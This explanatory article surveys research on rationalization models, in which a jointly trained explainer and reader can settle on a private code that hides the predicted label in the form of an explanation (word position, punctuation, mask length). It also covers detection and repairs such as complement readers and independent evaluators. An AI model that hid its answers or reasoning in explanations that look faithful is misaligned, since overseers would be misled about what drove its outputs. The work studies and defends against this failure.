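# How jointly trained explainers hide answers in the form of their explanations

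## How an explanation can carry an answer in its form

Explainable machine learning is the field that tries to show people why a model gave the output it did. A neural network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative computes its verdict with millions of numerical weights, and a person who inspects those weights learns almost nothing about the reasons. One way round this is to split the system in two and put the explanation in the middle. The *explainer* has the whole input and produces an explanation of it. The *reader* has only the explanation and must recover the answer from it. In *joint training*, developers update both parts on one shared measure of success, usually how close the reader comes to the correct answer. (Papers also call the explainer a generator, selector, prover or verbalizer, and the reader a predictor, simulator, verifier or reconstructor.)

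Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the version for text that most later work starts from. Their explainer marks every word of a text as selected or hidden. The pattern of marks is the *mask*, and the selected words are the *rationale*. For a beer review whose author gave five stars for looks, a good rationale would be the phrase about the beer's ruby colour. Nobody showed the system examples of good rationales. Training simply lowered a cost with three terms:

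cost = (reader's rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and hidden)

The squared error penalises the reader's wrong predictions. The word count keeps the selection short, and the switch count favours phrases over scattered words. The developers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. No term measures whether the words make sense as a reason. Lei and colleagues openly assume that a short selection is interpretable, and they concentrate on making it sufficient for the prediction.

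### Why the explanation seemed faithful by construction

Many earlier explanations of text classifiers were heat maps, which score each word by its apparent importance. In modern networks, the internal representation of one word can carry information from every other word in the text, so a high score on "gross" may not mean that "gross" mattered. Removing words before the reader runs seems to solve this problem. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) calls an explanation *faithful* if it reflects the information the model actually used, and argues that a snippet qualifies when it was "the only text available to the predictor". The paper's system trains the two parts separately, but advocates of joint training rely on the same argument. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses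 the term "certification of exclusion" for the guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction.

The guarantee covers less than it appears to. Although the reader never receives the hidden words, they can still affect which words the explainer selects, and the reader sees that selection.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* with a toy task that has two labels, 0 and 1. The explainer is good enough to work out the label from the full text, and it selects the first word if the label is 0 and the last word if the label is 1. If the text is "The lager poured flat and tasted of cardboard" (label 0), the reader sees "The" followed by blanks. If it is "I would happily order this again" (label 1), the reader sees blanks followed by "again". The reader can get the label right every time just by checking which end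 the word is at. The one-word rationale also does very well on brevity and continuity, but it explains nothing. Yu, Chang and colleagues call this *degeneration*, meaning that the rationale conveys the label through trivial features such as punctuation and position, and they found signs of it in a model trained on beer reviews.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant in which an ordinary, opaque classifier reads the whole review and decides whether it is positive or negative. A selector then passes on the first word if the decision was positive and the first two words if it was negative, and a reader learns to recover the decision from whether it receives one word or two. The system should be about as accurate as the opaque classifier, because that classifier makes the decision. Developers could then train a single network to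 imitate the classifier and selector together. This network would look like an ordinary explainer, with no visible division between deciding and selecting.

An explainer can encode the label in many ways besides position and length. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call all such cases "Trojan explanations" and list other examples, such as using commas for one class and full stops for another, or varying the number of capital letters or the distance between dashes. If the explainer selects evidence for every class except one, the reader can even infer that class from the absence of evidence.

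### How much a short selection can carry

Keeping the rationale short doesn't prevent the explainer from encoding the label in its choice of words. There are 100!/(10! × 90!), or about 1.7 × 10¹³, ways to choose 10 words out of 100. That choice can carry log₂(1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 44 bits of information, while a yes/no label needs only one bit.

Tighter limits still leave plenty of room to hide an answer. If the ten words must form one unbroken phrase, the phrase can start in 91 places, so the choice can carry 6.5 bits. The choice of a single word out of 100 can carry 6.6 bits. These figures assume that the reader can see where the selected words were in the text. Removing the gaps between the words hides their positions, but the reader still sees which words were selected and how many.

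Limiting the length of explanations can make the problem worse. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that if the input fully determines the label, and there are no more classes than input features, then a jointly trained system with a penalty on length does best by selecting at most one feature. Real evidence may take five or six words, while a code takes one, so the code incurs a smaller penalty. With longer inputs, there are enough possible masks to convey degrees of confidence too, so the reader can look up a probability for each class without using the selected content.

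One sure way to stop the mask itself from conveying the answer is to show the same positions for every input. But the explainer then no longer picks out what matters in each case, which was the reason for having one.

### How ordinary training arrives at a code

An explanation can come to carry the answer in its form without any intent to mislead. In the method of Lei and colleagues, each training step samples a few masks from the explainer, runs the reader on them and computes the loss. The update makes low-loss masks more probable and makes the reader better at predicting the label from the masks it has just received. The explainer's update depends on how low the loss was, regardless of the reason.

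Suppose that full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the explainer's starting weights happen to make it select them slightly more often in positive ones. The selections now link full stops with praise, even though the dataset doesn't, and the reader learns that link. Selecting a full stop in a positive review then lowers the loss, so the explainer does it more often and the link gets stronger. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) analyse this loop and show that it can start from a clean dataset. They give an example, which they acknowledge is cherry-picked, of a positive beer review for which the whole rationale was ".".

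To study the reader's role, they also dropped accuracy from the explainer's objective, so that it picked out 10% of each text more or less at random, and trained a reader on the fragments. The reader reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, but this did not carry over to new reviews. A second reader, trained on full texts, got about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained very little sentiment. This explainer had no incentive to send a code, and the first reader most likely memorised chance patterns in the training set. A flexible reader will therefore attach labels to meaningless fragments, and under full joint training the explainer's reward depends on such a reader.

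Once the explainer and the reader have settled on a poor selection, neither can easily leave it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up payoff table for a text of two sentences, A and B, where A is the better evidence. Both score −1 if the explainer selects A and the reader has learned to use A, and −2 if they have settled on B. If only the explainer then switches from B to A, the score falls to −10, and if only the reader switches, it falls to −20. Training that improves each part given the other will therefore stay at B.

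Jacovi and Goldberg gave a separate classifier only the mask, without the words, and had it guess the decision of the model that produced the mask. For a model of the Lei design, it guessed correctly 69.1% of the time on IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% of the time on news articles with four topics, where chance is 25%. The mask therefore contains information about the decision that a reader could use, though Jacovi and Goldberg grant that this does not prove the reader uses it. Some of that information may come from the texts themselves rather than a learned code, since reviewers might, for example, put complaints near the end. On the news articles, the mask-only classifier also scored 35.4% for a system whose parts were trained separately, so that training did not reward a code.

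### Four things that are easy to confuse

A **code in the form** exists when the explanation predicts the answer better than its visible content can. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) calls this *encoding* and gives a medical example. An explainer with a patient's full record shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and the hair colour if a common cold is likely. Neither fact bears on the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the diagnosis from which one the explainer shows.

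A **real but irrelevant correlation** exists in the data before any explainer uses it. In the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used, the ratings for different aspects of a beer have an average correlation of 63.5%, because people who like how a beer looks tend to like its smell too. A rationale about smell therefore helps predict the rating for looks. It is the wrong evidence, but it predicts the rating through what the words mean, and a reader could learn the same correlation from the reviews alone. By contrast, the full stop in the example from Liu and colleagues predicts nothing until the explainer starts choosing it.

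An explanation can also **state the answer outright**. *e-SNLI* (2018) is a collection of written explanations for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the large majority of cases, a person can easily tell from the explanation alone which of the three labels it was written for. For example, "The man cannot be asleep if he is running" shows that the label is contradiction. This is one form of *label leakage*, where an explanation makes the answer guessable without the input. It doesn't require a private convention between explainer and reader, and the explanation may still be a good reason for the label. But it causes a problem when explanations are scored by how well a reader guesses the label, because simply stating the label would score just as well.

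Finally, an explanation may be **plausible but unfaithful**. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. They also warn that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified like any other.

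The categories can overlap. Zheng and colleagues disguise their one-word-or-two code by having the selector pass on the three most positive words when the opaque classifier has decided "positive", and the three most negative when it has decided "negative". A person would find these rationales very reasonable, whatever the classifier had reacted to. The undisguised codes look absurd, but they are faithful in a narrow sense, since the reader depended only on the selection. Whether to call them faithful depends on what one wants explained. The selection is an accurate account of the reader's input, but it leaves out the explainer's decision, which is part of how the whole system got from the review to the rating. There is no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that researchers assess it through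 proxies with different assumptions, whose results can vary between tasks and models.

### Three questions for any explainer and reader

An explainer can encode an answer in anything it can vary and the reader can detect, such as position, length, punctuation or choice of synonym. Designers can limit these options. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) treat explanation as communication between an explainer and a "layperson". They barred the explainer from sending very common words such as "the", to rule out what they call trivial protocols. They also kept the layperson a simple model, reasoning that a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations.

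In joint training, the explainer and the reader settle together what a signal means. A signal such as "first word" can come to mean "negative" because the reader adapts to whatever the explainer does. This creates a *private code* that only the co-trained reader understands. If the reader learned what words mean elsewhere and does not adapt, the explainer has to use meanings it did not help to set.

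A test for hidden answers needs an evaluator that has not been trained on the explainer's outputs. *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out that an evaluator trained afresh on those outputs can learn the code and give the explanations high marks. Jethani and colleagues instead train their evaluator on inputs with randomly hidden parts, so the mask carries no information about the label and the evaluator can learn only from the visible content. If accuracy falls sharply when this evaluator replaces the model trained with the explainer, the likely cause is a private code. If accuracy holds up, the visible content does predict the answer, though it may do so through an irrelevant correlation, a stated verdict or a few carefully chosen happy words.

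## Beer reviews: highlighted words that signal the rating

On the website BeerAdvocate, drinkers describe a beer and give it up to five stars each for appearance, smell, palate, taste and overall impression. Lei and colleagues tested their word-highlighting model on 1.5 million of these reviews. The average review is 145 words long and covers several aspects in turn, so a model that predicts the appearance rating should highlight the part about appearance. The highlights are easy to check because annotators had marked which aspect each sentence covers in 994 of the reviews. Lei and colleagues used those marks only to score the highlights.

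### Learning to highlight without examples

The explainer is a recurrent neural network, which processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary. It processes the review in both directions, so its summary at each word can draw on the whole text. From that summary it computes the probability of selecting the word, perhaps 0.8 for "ruby" and 0.1 for "the". It then randomly draws a mask z from these probabilities, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is selected and 0 if it is hidden. In the simpler version, the draws are independent of each other given the text. In the other version, each draw also depends on the earlier ones, which helps the explainer select whole phrases.

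The reader is a second recurrent network that takes the selected words and outputs a rating from 0 to 1. Lei and colleagues set λ₁, the penalty for each selected word, between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and λ₂, the penalty for each switch between selected and hidden, to twice λ₁. At λ₁ = 0.0003, selecting a ten-word phrase from the middle of a review adds a penalty of 10 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0042. Selecting the same ten words in five separate pieces adds 0.009. Their best reader of full reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087, so the penalties matter about as much as the prediction error.

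Selecting a word is all-or-nothing, so ordinary gradient descent can't pass through the mask from the reader to the explainer. Lei and colleagues estimate the explainer's gradient from sampled masks instead:

gradient of expected cost = average over sampled masks of [cost(z) × gradient of log p(z | x)]

Here p(z | x) is the probability of mask z for review x. The cost is a single number for the whole mask, so it doesn't show which selected word helped the reader.

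To weaken the correlation between aspects, Lei and colleagues chose 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect in which the other ratings poorly predicted that aspect's rating. After the explainer was trained on these reviews, 96.3% of the words it selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. For a model that ranked words by attention weights, a common measure of importance inside neural networks, the figures for the same three aspects were 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%.

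These results are good, but they only show that the explainer finds the right sentence, because a highlighted comma in the appearance sentence counts as correct, just like "ruby".

### Colour words that seemed to stand for labels

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes an experiment in which finding the right sentence does not help. Many reviewers begin their remarks on looks with "appearance:" or "a:", so Yu, Chang and colleagues could keep only those remarks. They then trained a model of the Lei design to predict whether the reviewer had rated the appearance above 0.5. They penalized the model if its rationale had more than three pieces or took up more than 20% of the words.

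The explainer tended to select colours. One positive review praised a dark beer for its "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (the foam left on the glass), but the explainer selected "dark-brown/black color". In a negative review that called the beer "pretty gross" and compared it to swamp water, the explainer selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and two instances of "no".

Most appearance reviews start with the colour, so the explainer nearly always has a colour word to show. If it can work out the label from the full text, it can show some colours for positive reviews and others for negative ones, and the reader can learn which colours go with which label. The reader's accuracy was 76.4% on held-out reviews, compared with 82.3% for a model given the full text. Yu, Chang and colleagues take the lower accuracy as a sign that this colour code fitted the training reviews but generalised badly.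 This is plausible, since Liu and colleagues found that a reader can fit even randomly selected words in training and then fail on new reviews.

Still, this evidence is only suggestive. An explainer that selected weak but genuine evidence would also lose accuracy, and "washed out yellow" is a real complaint about a beer. Yu, Chang and colleagues call the colour words only "a clue of degeneration". A better test would use an independent reader that had learned the meaning of colour words from full reviews.

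Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such codes in other datasets. They measured each rationale's length, counted its capital letters, commas, full stops, dashes, brackets and a few other characters, and trained a small network to predict the model's decision from these features alone. For a model of the Lei design on IMDB film reviews, the network was right 57.8% of the time. With the same features from the full reviews, its accuracy was 51.2%, which is close to chance. So the explainer's selections strengthen the link between punctuation and the decision, though the caveat about their mask-only test applies here too.

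Codes based on position also occur in practice. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that its own highlighting network degenerated in most cases, usually by encoding the class in the position of the selected sentence, and often by using the first sentence of the document. To screen for this, the researchers divided documents into ten stretches, compared how often the selections for each class fell in each stretch, and rejected any saved version of the model in which the classes differed by more than 20% in any stretch. This check is sensible and easy to run, but it would not catch a code based on colour words.

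### An explainer that starts from the verdict

Yu, Chang and colleagues also found that the Lei design lost accuracy. A classifier given full reviews covering all aspects predicted whether the appearance rating was positive or negative with 87.6% accuracy, but the Lei design reached only 82.1% when the rationale was 10% of the words. They suspected that the explainer had trouble working out the label and the evidence for it at the same time. A yes/no label also gives it less feedback than a star rating. When they trained the same design to predict the numerical rating, 90.1% of the selected words came from the right sentences, compared with 86.1% for the yes/no task.

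Their solution was to give the explainer a predicted label, a design they call "introspective". An ordinary classifier first reads the full review and predicts the label, ỹ. The explainer then uses both the review and ỹ to select the words. The classifier is trained beforehand, so ỹ is fairly accurate from the explainer's first training step.

This makes a code much easier to form. Without ỹ, an explainer that signals the label through the first or last word must learn to classify reviews itself, with only the losses of sampled masks to learn from. Until it classifies well, its signal is mostly noise and the reader gains little by relying on it. With ỹ as an input, the explainer only needs a rule such as "select a full stop if ỹ is positive and a comma if it is negative", and can ignore the rest of the review.

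A reader that decodes ỹ perfectly is as accurate as the classifier, while one that relies on what a few highlighted words mean will usually be less accurate. Yu, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their label-aware explainer makes degeneration worse unless something else prevents it.

### Three conditions for a good rationale

They set three conditions to rule out degeneration. Let X be the review and Y the label. Let R be the rationale, which is the review with the unselected words blanked out, and let Rᶜ be its complement, which is the review with the selected words blanked out.

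- Sufficiency: p(Y | R) = p(Y | X)
- Comprehensiveness: H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h
- Compactness: Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ s and Σᵢ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁| ≤ c

Sufficiency means the rationale predicts the label as well as the full review does. Comprehensiveness means the complement leaves more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does, by a margin h that the developers choose. The conditional entropy H(Y | R) measures how uncertain the label remains, on average, for someone who knows R. For a yes/no label, it lies between 0 and 1 bit. Compactness limits the selection to at most s words and c switches between selected and hidden words.

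The first-word/last-word code satisfies sufficiency and compactness, so the original cost function can't exclude it. But it leaves nearly the whole review in the complement, where a reader can still tell the label. H(Y | Rᶜ) is therefore close to 0, and comprehensiveness fails for any positive h.

### A third player that reads the complement

The complement's entropy isn't directly observable, so Yu, Chang and colleagues estimate it with a third network. This complement reader receives Rᶜ and learns to predict the label from it. Write L_p for the reader's loss and L_comp for the complement reader's loss. Both are cross-entropies, which are low when a model gives the correct label a high probability. The explainer then minimises

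L_p + λ_g L_gap + λ_s L_short + λ_c L_cont

with

- L_gap = max{L_p − L_comp + h, 0}
- L_short = max{Σᵢ zᵢ − s, 0}
- L_cont = max{Σᵢ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁| − c, 0}

(The published version of L_cont takes the maximum at each word separately, which would make the penalty zero whenever c is 1 or more. The form here matches the compactness condition.)

Suppose h is 0.2, the reader's loss is 0.30 and the complement reader's loss is 0.35. Then L_gap is 0.15. The explainer can reduce it by moving predictive words from the complement into the rationale, which raises the complement reader's loss. Once that loss reaches 0.50, L_gap is zero and the explainer can gain nothing further from this term. The complement reader keeps adapting to the words that remain. In the actual training, Yu, Chang and colleagues replaced the two prediction losses in the explainer's reward with accuracies to keep the reward within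 bounds.

They prove that a selection rule meeting all three conditions is a global optimum of the combined loss. The argument goes term by term. A sufficiently powerful reader can bring L_p down to H(Y | R). The rationale comes from the review and can't contain more information about the label than the review does, so H(Y | R) ≥ H(Y | X), with equality exactly when sufficiency holds. L_gap is zero exactly when comprehensiveness holds, and the last two terms are zero exactly when compactness holds. A rule that meets every condition therefore minimises every term at once. (The published proof has a misplaced minus sign in front of the entropies, but the argument works once it is removed.)

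The theorem assumes that such a rule exists. If forty words in a review indicate its rating and the limit is eight, no selection can be both compact and comprehensive. The theorem also doesn't show that training three networks against each other with sampled masks will find the optimum.

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) had independently arrived at a similar design in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, for a different reason. Their model highlights personal attacks in online comments. The worst insult alone might be enough for the prediction, but if the model highlighted only that one, the commenter could conclude that the other insults were acceptable. A complement reader pushes the explainer to highlight all of them.

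### What the third player changed

The main experiment reused the appearance-only reviews, now with equal numbers of positive and negative labels. Yu, Chang and colleagues limited every system to about eight selected words in four pieces. In a second experiment, on relation classification, a model reads a sentence with two marked nouns and chooses one of 19 labels for how they relate, such as cause and effect. The limit there was about six words in three pieces. For the systems without a third player, the researchers trained a separate reader on the complement afterwards, only to measure its accuracy. A good system should have high accuracy from the rationale and low accuracy from the complement.

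| System | Beer: rationale | Beer: complement | Relations: rationale | Relations: complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text selected | 87.1% | 51.3% | 77.8% | 4.9% |
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% | 51.8% | 64.9% |
| Lei design | 81.4% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 36.8% |
| Lei design + third player | 82.9% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 30.9% |
| Label-aware | 87.0% | 85.8% | 75.2% | 56.6% |
| Label-aware + third player | 85.3% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 29.1% |

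The label-aware explainer without a third player is the clearest case of degeneration here. Its reader reached 87.0% on eight words, about the same as with the full text. But the complement still gave 85.8%, more than the 83.1% it gave when the eight words were selected at random. If the explainer had picked out the evidence, the complement should have scored much lower. Some of the 85.8% may come from the blanks in the complement, which show where the selected words were and would therefore also reveal a position code.

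Adding the third player lowered the complement's accuracy to 73.6% and the model's accuracy by 1.7 points. That is a large improvement, though the complement's accuracy is still far above the 51.3% that corresponds to no text. For the original Lei design, the third player made little difference on beer, lowering the complement's accuracy from 74.6% to 73.2%. Most of its benefit therefore came from repairing damage that the label-aware explainer had caused.

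The reviews covering all aspects show the same pattern. With 10% of the words selected, the label-aware explainer raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1%, but the share of selected words from appearance sentences fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. Adding the third player restored that share to 85.7% and kept accuracy at 86.2%. With 20% selected, the rationale covered 80.0% of the annotated words in the Lei design, 59.6% with the label-aware explainer, and 79.4% when the label-aware explainer had a third player. Coverage was highest, at 85.2%, when the third player was added to the Lei design without giving that design the label.

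Yu, Chang and colleagues expected degeneration to be less visible in relation classification because the task has many more labels. They still found cases where the Lei design left out one of the two nouns whose relation was being classified. In a sentence about bird flu viruses causing human infections, it selected "viruses" and "caused" but not "infections", which the label-aware system with a third player included. That system could also select too much. In a sentence about working at a software company to pay off college loans, it included "loans", which has no bearing on how "software" relates to "company". The researchers suspect such words happen to correlate with the labels in the dataset.

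Two people also evaluated the complement, reading appearance reviews with every rationale word replaced by an asterisk. They first guessed whether each review was positive, then chose "unknown" if the remaining text hadn't given them enough information to tell. This order was meant to stop them from choosing "unknown" to save time. For the label-aware system with a third player, they chose "unknown" for 54.0% of the reviews and guessed 58.0% correctly. For the Lei design, they chose "unknown" for 43.5% and guessed 63.5% correctly. So the new system removed more of the evidence that people can recognise. But the two systems differ in both the label input and the third player, so the test can't separate their effects.

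Results were weaker on a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system, where the task was to find questions similar to a given one using 20% of the words. The words selected by the label-aware system with a third player scored 48.6 on a standard ranking measure, and the remaining words scored 48.4. Yu, Chang and colleagues suggest that the questions contain too many informative words for a short selection to capture, and that training may have stopped too early.

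Two years later, Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared the three-player model with the Lei design and found no consistent gain on beer reviews. They measured F1, which combines precision with coverage of the annotated words. The three-player model scored 68.2 against the Lei design's 72.8 for appearance, 66.7 against 65.9 for smell and 50.3 against 51.0 for palate. On film reviews, where annotators had marked many short phrases, the three-player model did somewhat better, scoring 28.0 against 24.1.

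A complement reader also responds to anything that predicts the label, relevant or not. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, trained the three-player model on reviews whose ratings for different aspects were strongly correlated. Only 13% to 16% of the words it selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance, though it predicted the label correctly about 80% of the time. When ratings are correlated, leaving a remark about smell in the complement increases the explainer's loss. Chang and colleagues point out that if a comma at the start of a review predicted the label, the complement reader would push the explainer to select the comma.

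### Whether the reader uses the evidence

Even if training puts all the evidence in the rationale, the reader could still ignore it. Zheng and colleagues extend their one-word-or-two code so that the explainer adds all the relevant words to the rationale, but the reader predicts only from the number of opening words it received. The rationale is sufficient and the complement contains no evidence, yet the prediction doesn't depend on the evidence. They note that the extra words make the problem harder to spot because the rationale looks more reasonable.

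This particular code might not survive the third player. As Yu, Chang and colleagues define the complement, it has a blank wherever the explainer took a word, so the complement reader can work out the mask and read the same signal. If Z is the mask, then H(Y | Rᶜ) ≤ H(Y | Z), and comprehensiveness implies

H(Y | Z) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

The mask alone must therefore leave at least h more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does. This limits how much information about the label the mask can encode, but doesn't rule out such encoding. If the rationale determines a yes/no label and h is 0.2 bits, the mask can still carry up to 0.8 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify the label.

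Carton and colleagues treated the visible blanks as a flaw. In their task, a comment with many blanks probably contained many attacks, so the complement reader could do well from the blanks alone. They fixed this by giving about half the comments in each training batch the mask of a comment from the opposite end of the scale. This makes the complement reader rely on the remaining words, as intended, but the reader also stops detecting codes in the mask, so the explainer is no longer penalized for using one.

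Under both designs, the explainer can still convey the label through a code in its choice of words. For example, it could select all the evidence plus one filler word, and the reader could learn to associate some fillers with positive reviews and others with negative ones. The complement would show that a word is missing but not which one, unless the context reveals it. More generally, the three conditions concern how much information the rationale and the complement contain, not which part of the rationale the reader uses. If the evidence and the code predict the label equally well, the reader's loss is the same whichever it uses.

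The third player plausibly helps anyway. Once the evidence is in the rationale, the reader can already predict the label fairly well, so a code adds less. Selecting only eight words also leaves less room for a code.

But the beer results don't show whether the label-aware explainer chose better words or passed some of the classifier's decision to the reader through the form of its selection. With the third player in place, accuracy from the complement was almost the same for the Lei design and the label-aware explainer, at 73.2% and 73.6%. Their readers reached 82.9% and 85.3%. An independent reader could help distinguish the two possibilities, but Yu, Chang and colleagues measured accuracy only with readers trained on the explainer's own selections. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the mask alone predicts the decision in three highlighting systems, but none of them had a complement reader.

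One could also try to understand the explainer directly, as Zheng and colleagues recommend. When they replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, an explainer of the Lei design changed its selection in 23% of the cases where the model's prediction stayed the same. They also showed graduate students with machine-learning experience ten of the model's real decisions, then asked them to match rationales to the original and altered versions of other sentences. The students got 45 out of 80 right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

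## Later repairs to word-highlighting models

The complement reader penalises an explainer for leaving evidence in the words it doesn't select, but the main reader still learns only from the words it does select. Most later repairs target this dependence because it drives the feedback loop. The reader overfits to an untrained explainer's poor selections, and the loss then rewards the explainer for making more of them.

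Wei Liu and co-workers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology developed several of these repairs. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reviewer who complains that "stale cereal grains dominate" a beer's smell. A model of the Lei design selects only a hyphen from this review, yet correctly predicts a negative rating, presumably because its reader had learned to associate hyphens with negative ratings. The group also found that the reader learns faster than the explainer. Rationales were best when the reader's learning rate, which sets the size of its training steps, was about a fifth of the explainer's.

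Such a reader may learn little about what the text means, and testing it on full texts is a simple check. In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained the Lei design on hotel reviews and then gave its reader the full reviews. For service, accuracy fell from 96.5% on the rationales to 50.0% on the full text. For cleanliness, it fell from 95.5% to 50.5% because the reader classified every full review as negative. A reader used to short fragments might fail on long texts for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that a code exists. But full-text accuracy tracked rationale quality. Among five versions trained on service with different settings, the one with 50.0% full-text accuracy had the worst overlap with human annotations (F1 26.3), and the one with 96.0% had the best (38.2).

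### Why a poor selection is hard to leave

Yu, Zhang and colleagues call this trap *interlocking* and trace it to the shape of the loss. In their payoff table for a text with two sentences, A is better evidence than B, but the explainer and the reader can both settle on B. Let p be the probability that the explainer selects A. With the payoffs written as losses, the expected losses are:

- for a reader that has learned to use A: 1 × p + 20 × (1 − p) = 20 − 19p
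- for a reader that has learned to use B: 10 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 8p

If the reader always adapts to the explainer, the loss is the smaller of the two. It is 2 when the explainer always selects B, rises to about 7.3 at p = 2/3, and drops to 1 when the explainer always selects A. Because the loss rises before it falls, training that moves in small downhill steps will never leave B.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues prove that this shape is general. For any fixed reader, the expected loss is linear in the selection probabilities. The loss with the best reader is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave (it bulges upwards) and is lowest at the extremes, where the explainer always makes the same choice.

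With soft attention, the explainer passes on both sentences with weights, such as 0.7 and 0.3, instead of choosing one. Under certain assumptions this makes the loss convex, so it has a single valley and no bulge. But the lowest loss usually comes from giving weight to both sentences, because the reader does better with more information, and the weights no longer single out the evidence.

Their repair, A2R, uses both kinds of selection. The explainer produces one set of weights. An attention reader receives the full text, softly weighted, and the ordinary reader receives only the parts with the highest weights. The training objectives are:

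- explainer and attention reader: L_a + λ L_JS
- ordinary reader: L_r + λ L_JS

L_a and L_r are the two readers' prediction losses, and L_JS measures how much their predicted probabilities differ. The explainer learns mainly from a reader that receives some information from every sentence. After training, only the ordinary reader is used.

To test A2R, the researchers first trained the ordinary reader only on the opening sentences of beer reviews, which usually describe appearance, and then trained the whole system to predict the smell rating. After 20 passes through the data with this bad start, the Lei design selected the opening sentence in 80.5% of reviews and had an F1 of 11.0. A2R selected it in 41.5% and had an F1 of 46.3. Neither system recovered for palate. With a normal start, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, and made almost no difference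 for appearance.

A2R still allows the explanation to encode the answer. Its attention reader runs a recurrent network over the full text and applies the weights to the network's internal states. The state at a full stop can summarise the whole review, so this reader may predict well even when all the weight is on the full stop. The pattern of weights can also signal the label. L_JS makes the two readers agree, but does not constrain what either of them relies on.

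### Changing how the reader learns

FR shares one encoder, the network that turns words into vectors, between the explainer and the reader. The encoder first processes the full text, and a small layer on top selects words. The encoder then processes only the selected words, and another small layer predicts the label. Because the encoder must also find evidence in full reviews, it should be less likely to specialise in hyphens. On beer reviews, FR raised F1 for appearance from 72.3 to 82.8.

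Liu and colleagues also give a proof that, at the optimum, FR's reader gives the same output for every uninformative rationale. This would rule out many codes, but the proof has a gap. In one step, they infer that two selections are equal because the reader's predictions from them are equal, but a reader can give the same prediction for different selections. A shared encoder can still learn that a selected first word means "positive".

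Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, keep the Lei design and slow the reader down. Their argument uses the reader's Lipschitz constant L, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Take one rationale from a negative review and one from a positive review, at a distance d from each other. If the reader's errors on them are ε₁ and ε₂, then

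ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ 1 − L × d

Two meaningless fragments tend to be close together. Suppose the distance between them is d, and the reader's output can change by at most L per unit of distance. If d is 0.1 and L is 2, the reader's errors on the two fragments must add up to at least 0.8, so it can't be confidently right about both. If L is 10, it can separate them perfectly. In practice, training the reader slowly keeps L small, so the loss falls mainly when the explainer selects fragments that are far apart, such as praise and complaint. Liu and colleagues multiply the reader's learning rate by the share of words selected, so a reader that receives 15% of the text learns at 15% of the explainer's rate. The F1 score for appearance rose from 73.2 to 84.5.

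However, words that are far apart aren't necessarily evidence of a beer's quality. An explainer could highlight "coffee" for good beers and "lemon" for bad ones, and those words may also be far apart. A slow reader would take longer to learn that code, but could still learn it.

The FR and slower-reader experiments include a direct test with a planted code. Before joint training, the researchers taught the explainer to select the first word of a review for one label and leave it out for the other. They stopped once this signal predicted the label with a given accuracy. The table shows the F1 of the rationales for palate after joint training.

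| Accuracy of planted signal | Lei design | Shared encoder | Slower reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal planted | 65.5 | 67.0 | 67.4 |
| At least 65% | 42.7 | 63.4 | 61.0 |
| At least 70% | 10.8 | 58.1 | 62.6 |
| At least 75% | 8.8 | 51.0 | 59.7 |

With the strongest signal, the Lei design still predicted 87.6% of labels correctly, so the problem did not show in its accuracy. Both repairs kept most of their rationale quality, and the slower reader kept more. But F1 only measures overlap with the words that people marked, so a rationale with all of those words plus a signalling first word would score almost as well as one without the signal.

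*MGR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains several explainers with different starting weights and learning rates alongside one reader, and averages the losses. If one explainer picks hyphens mostly in negative reviews and another picks them mostly in positive ones, hyphens give the reader little information about a review's sentiment.

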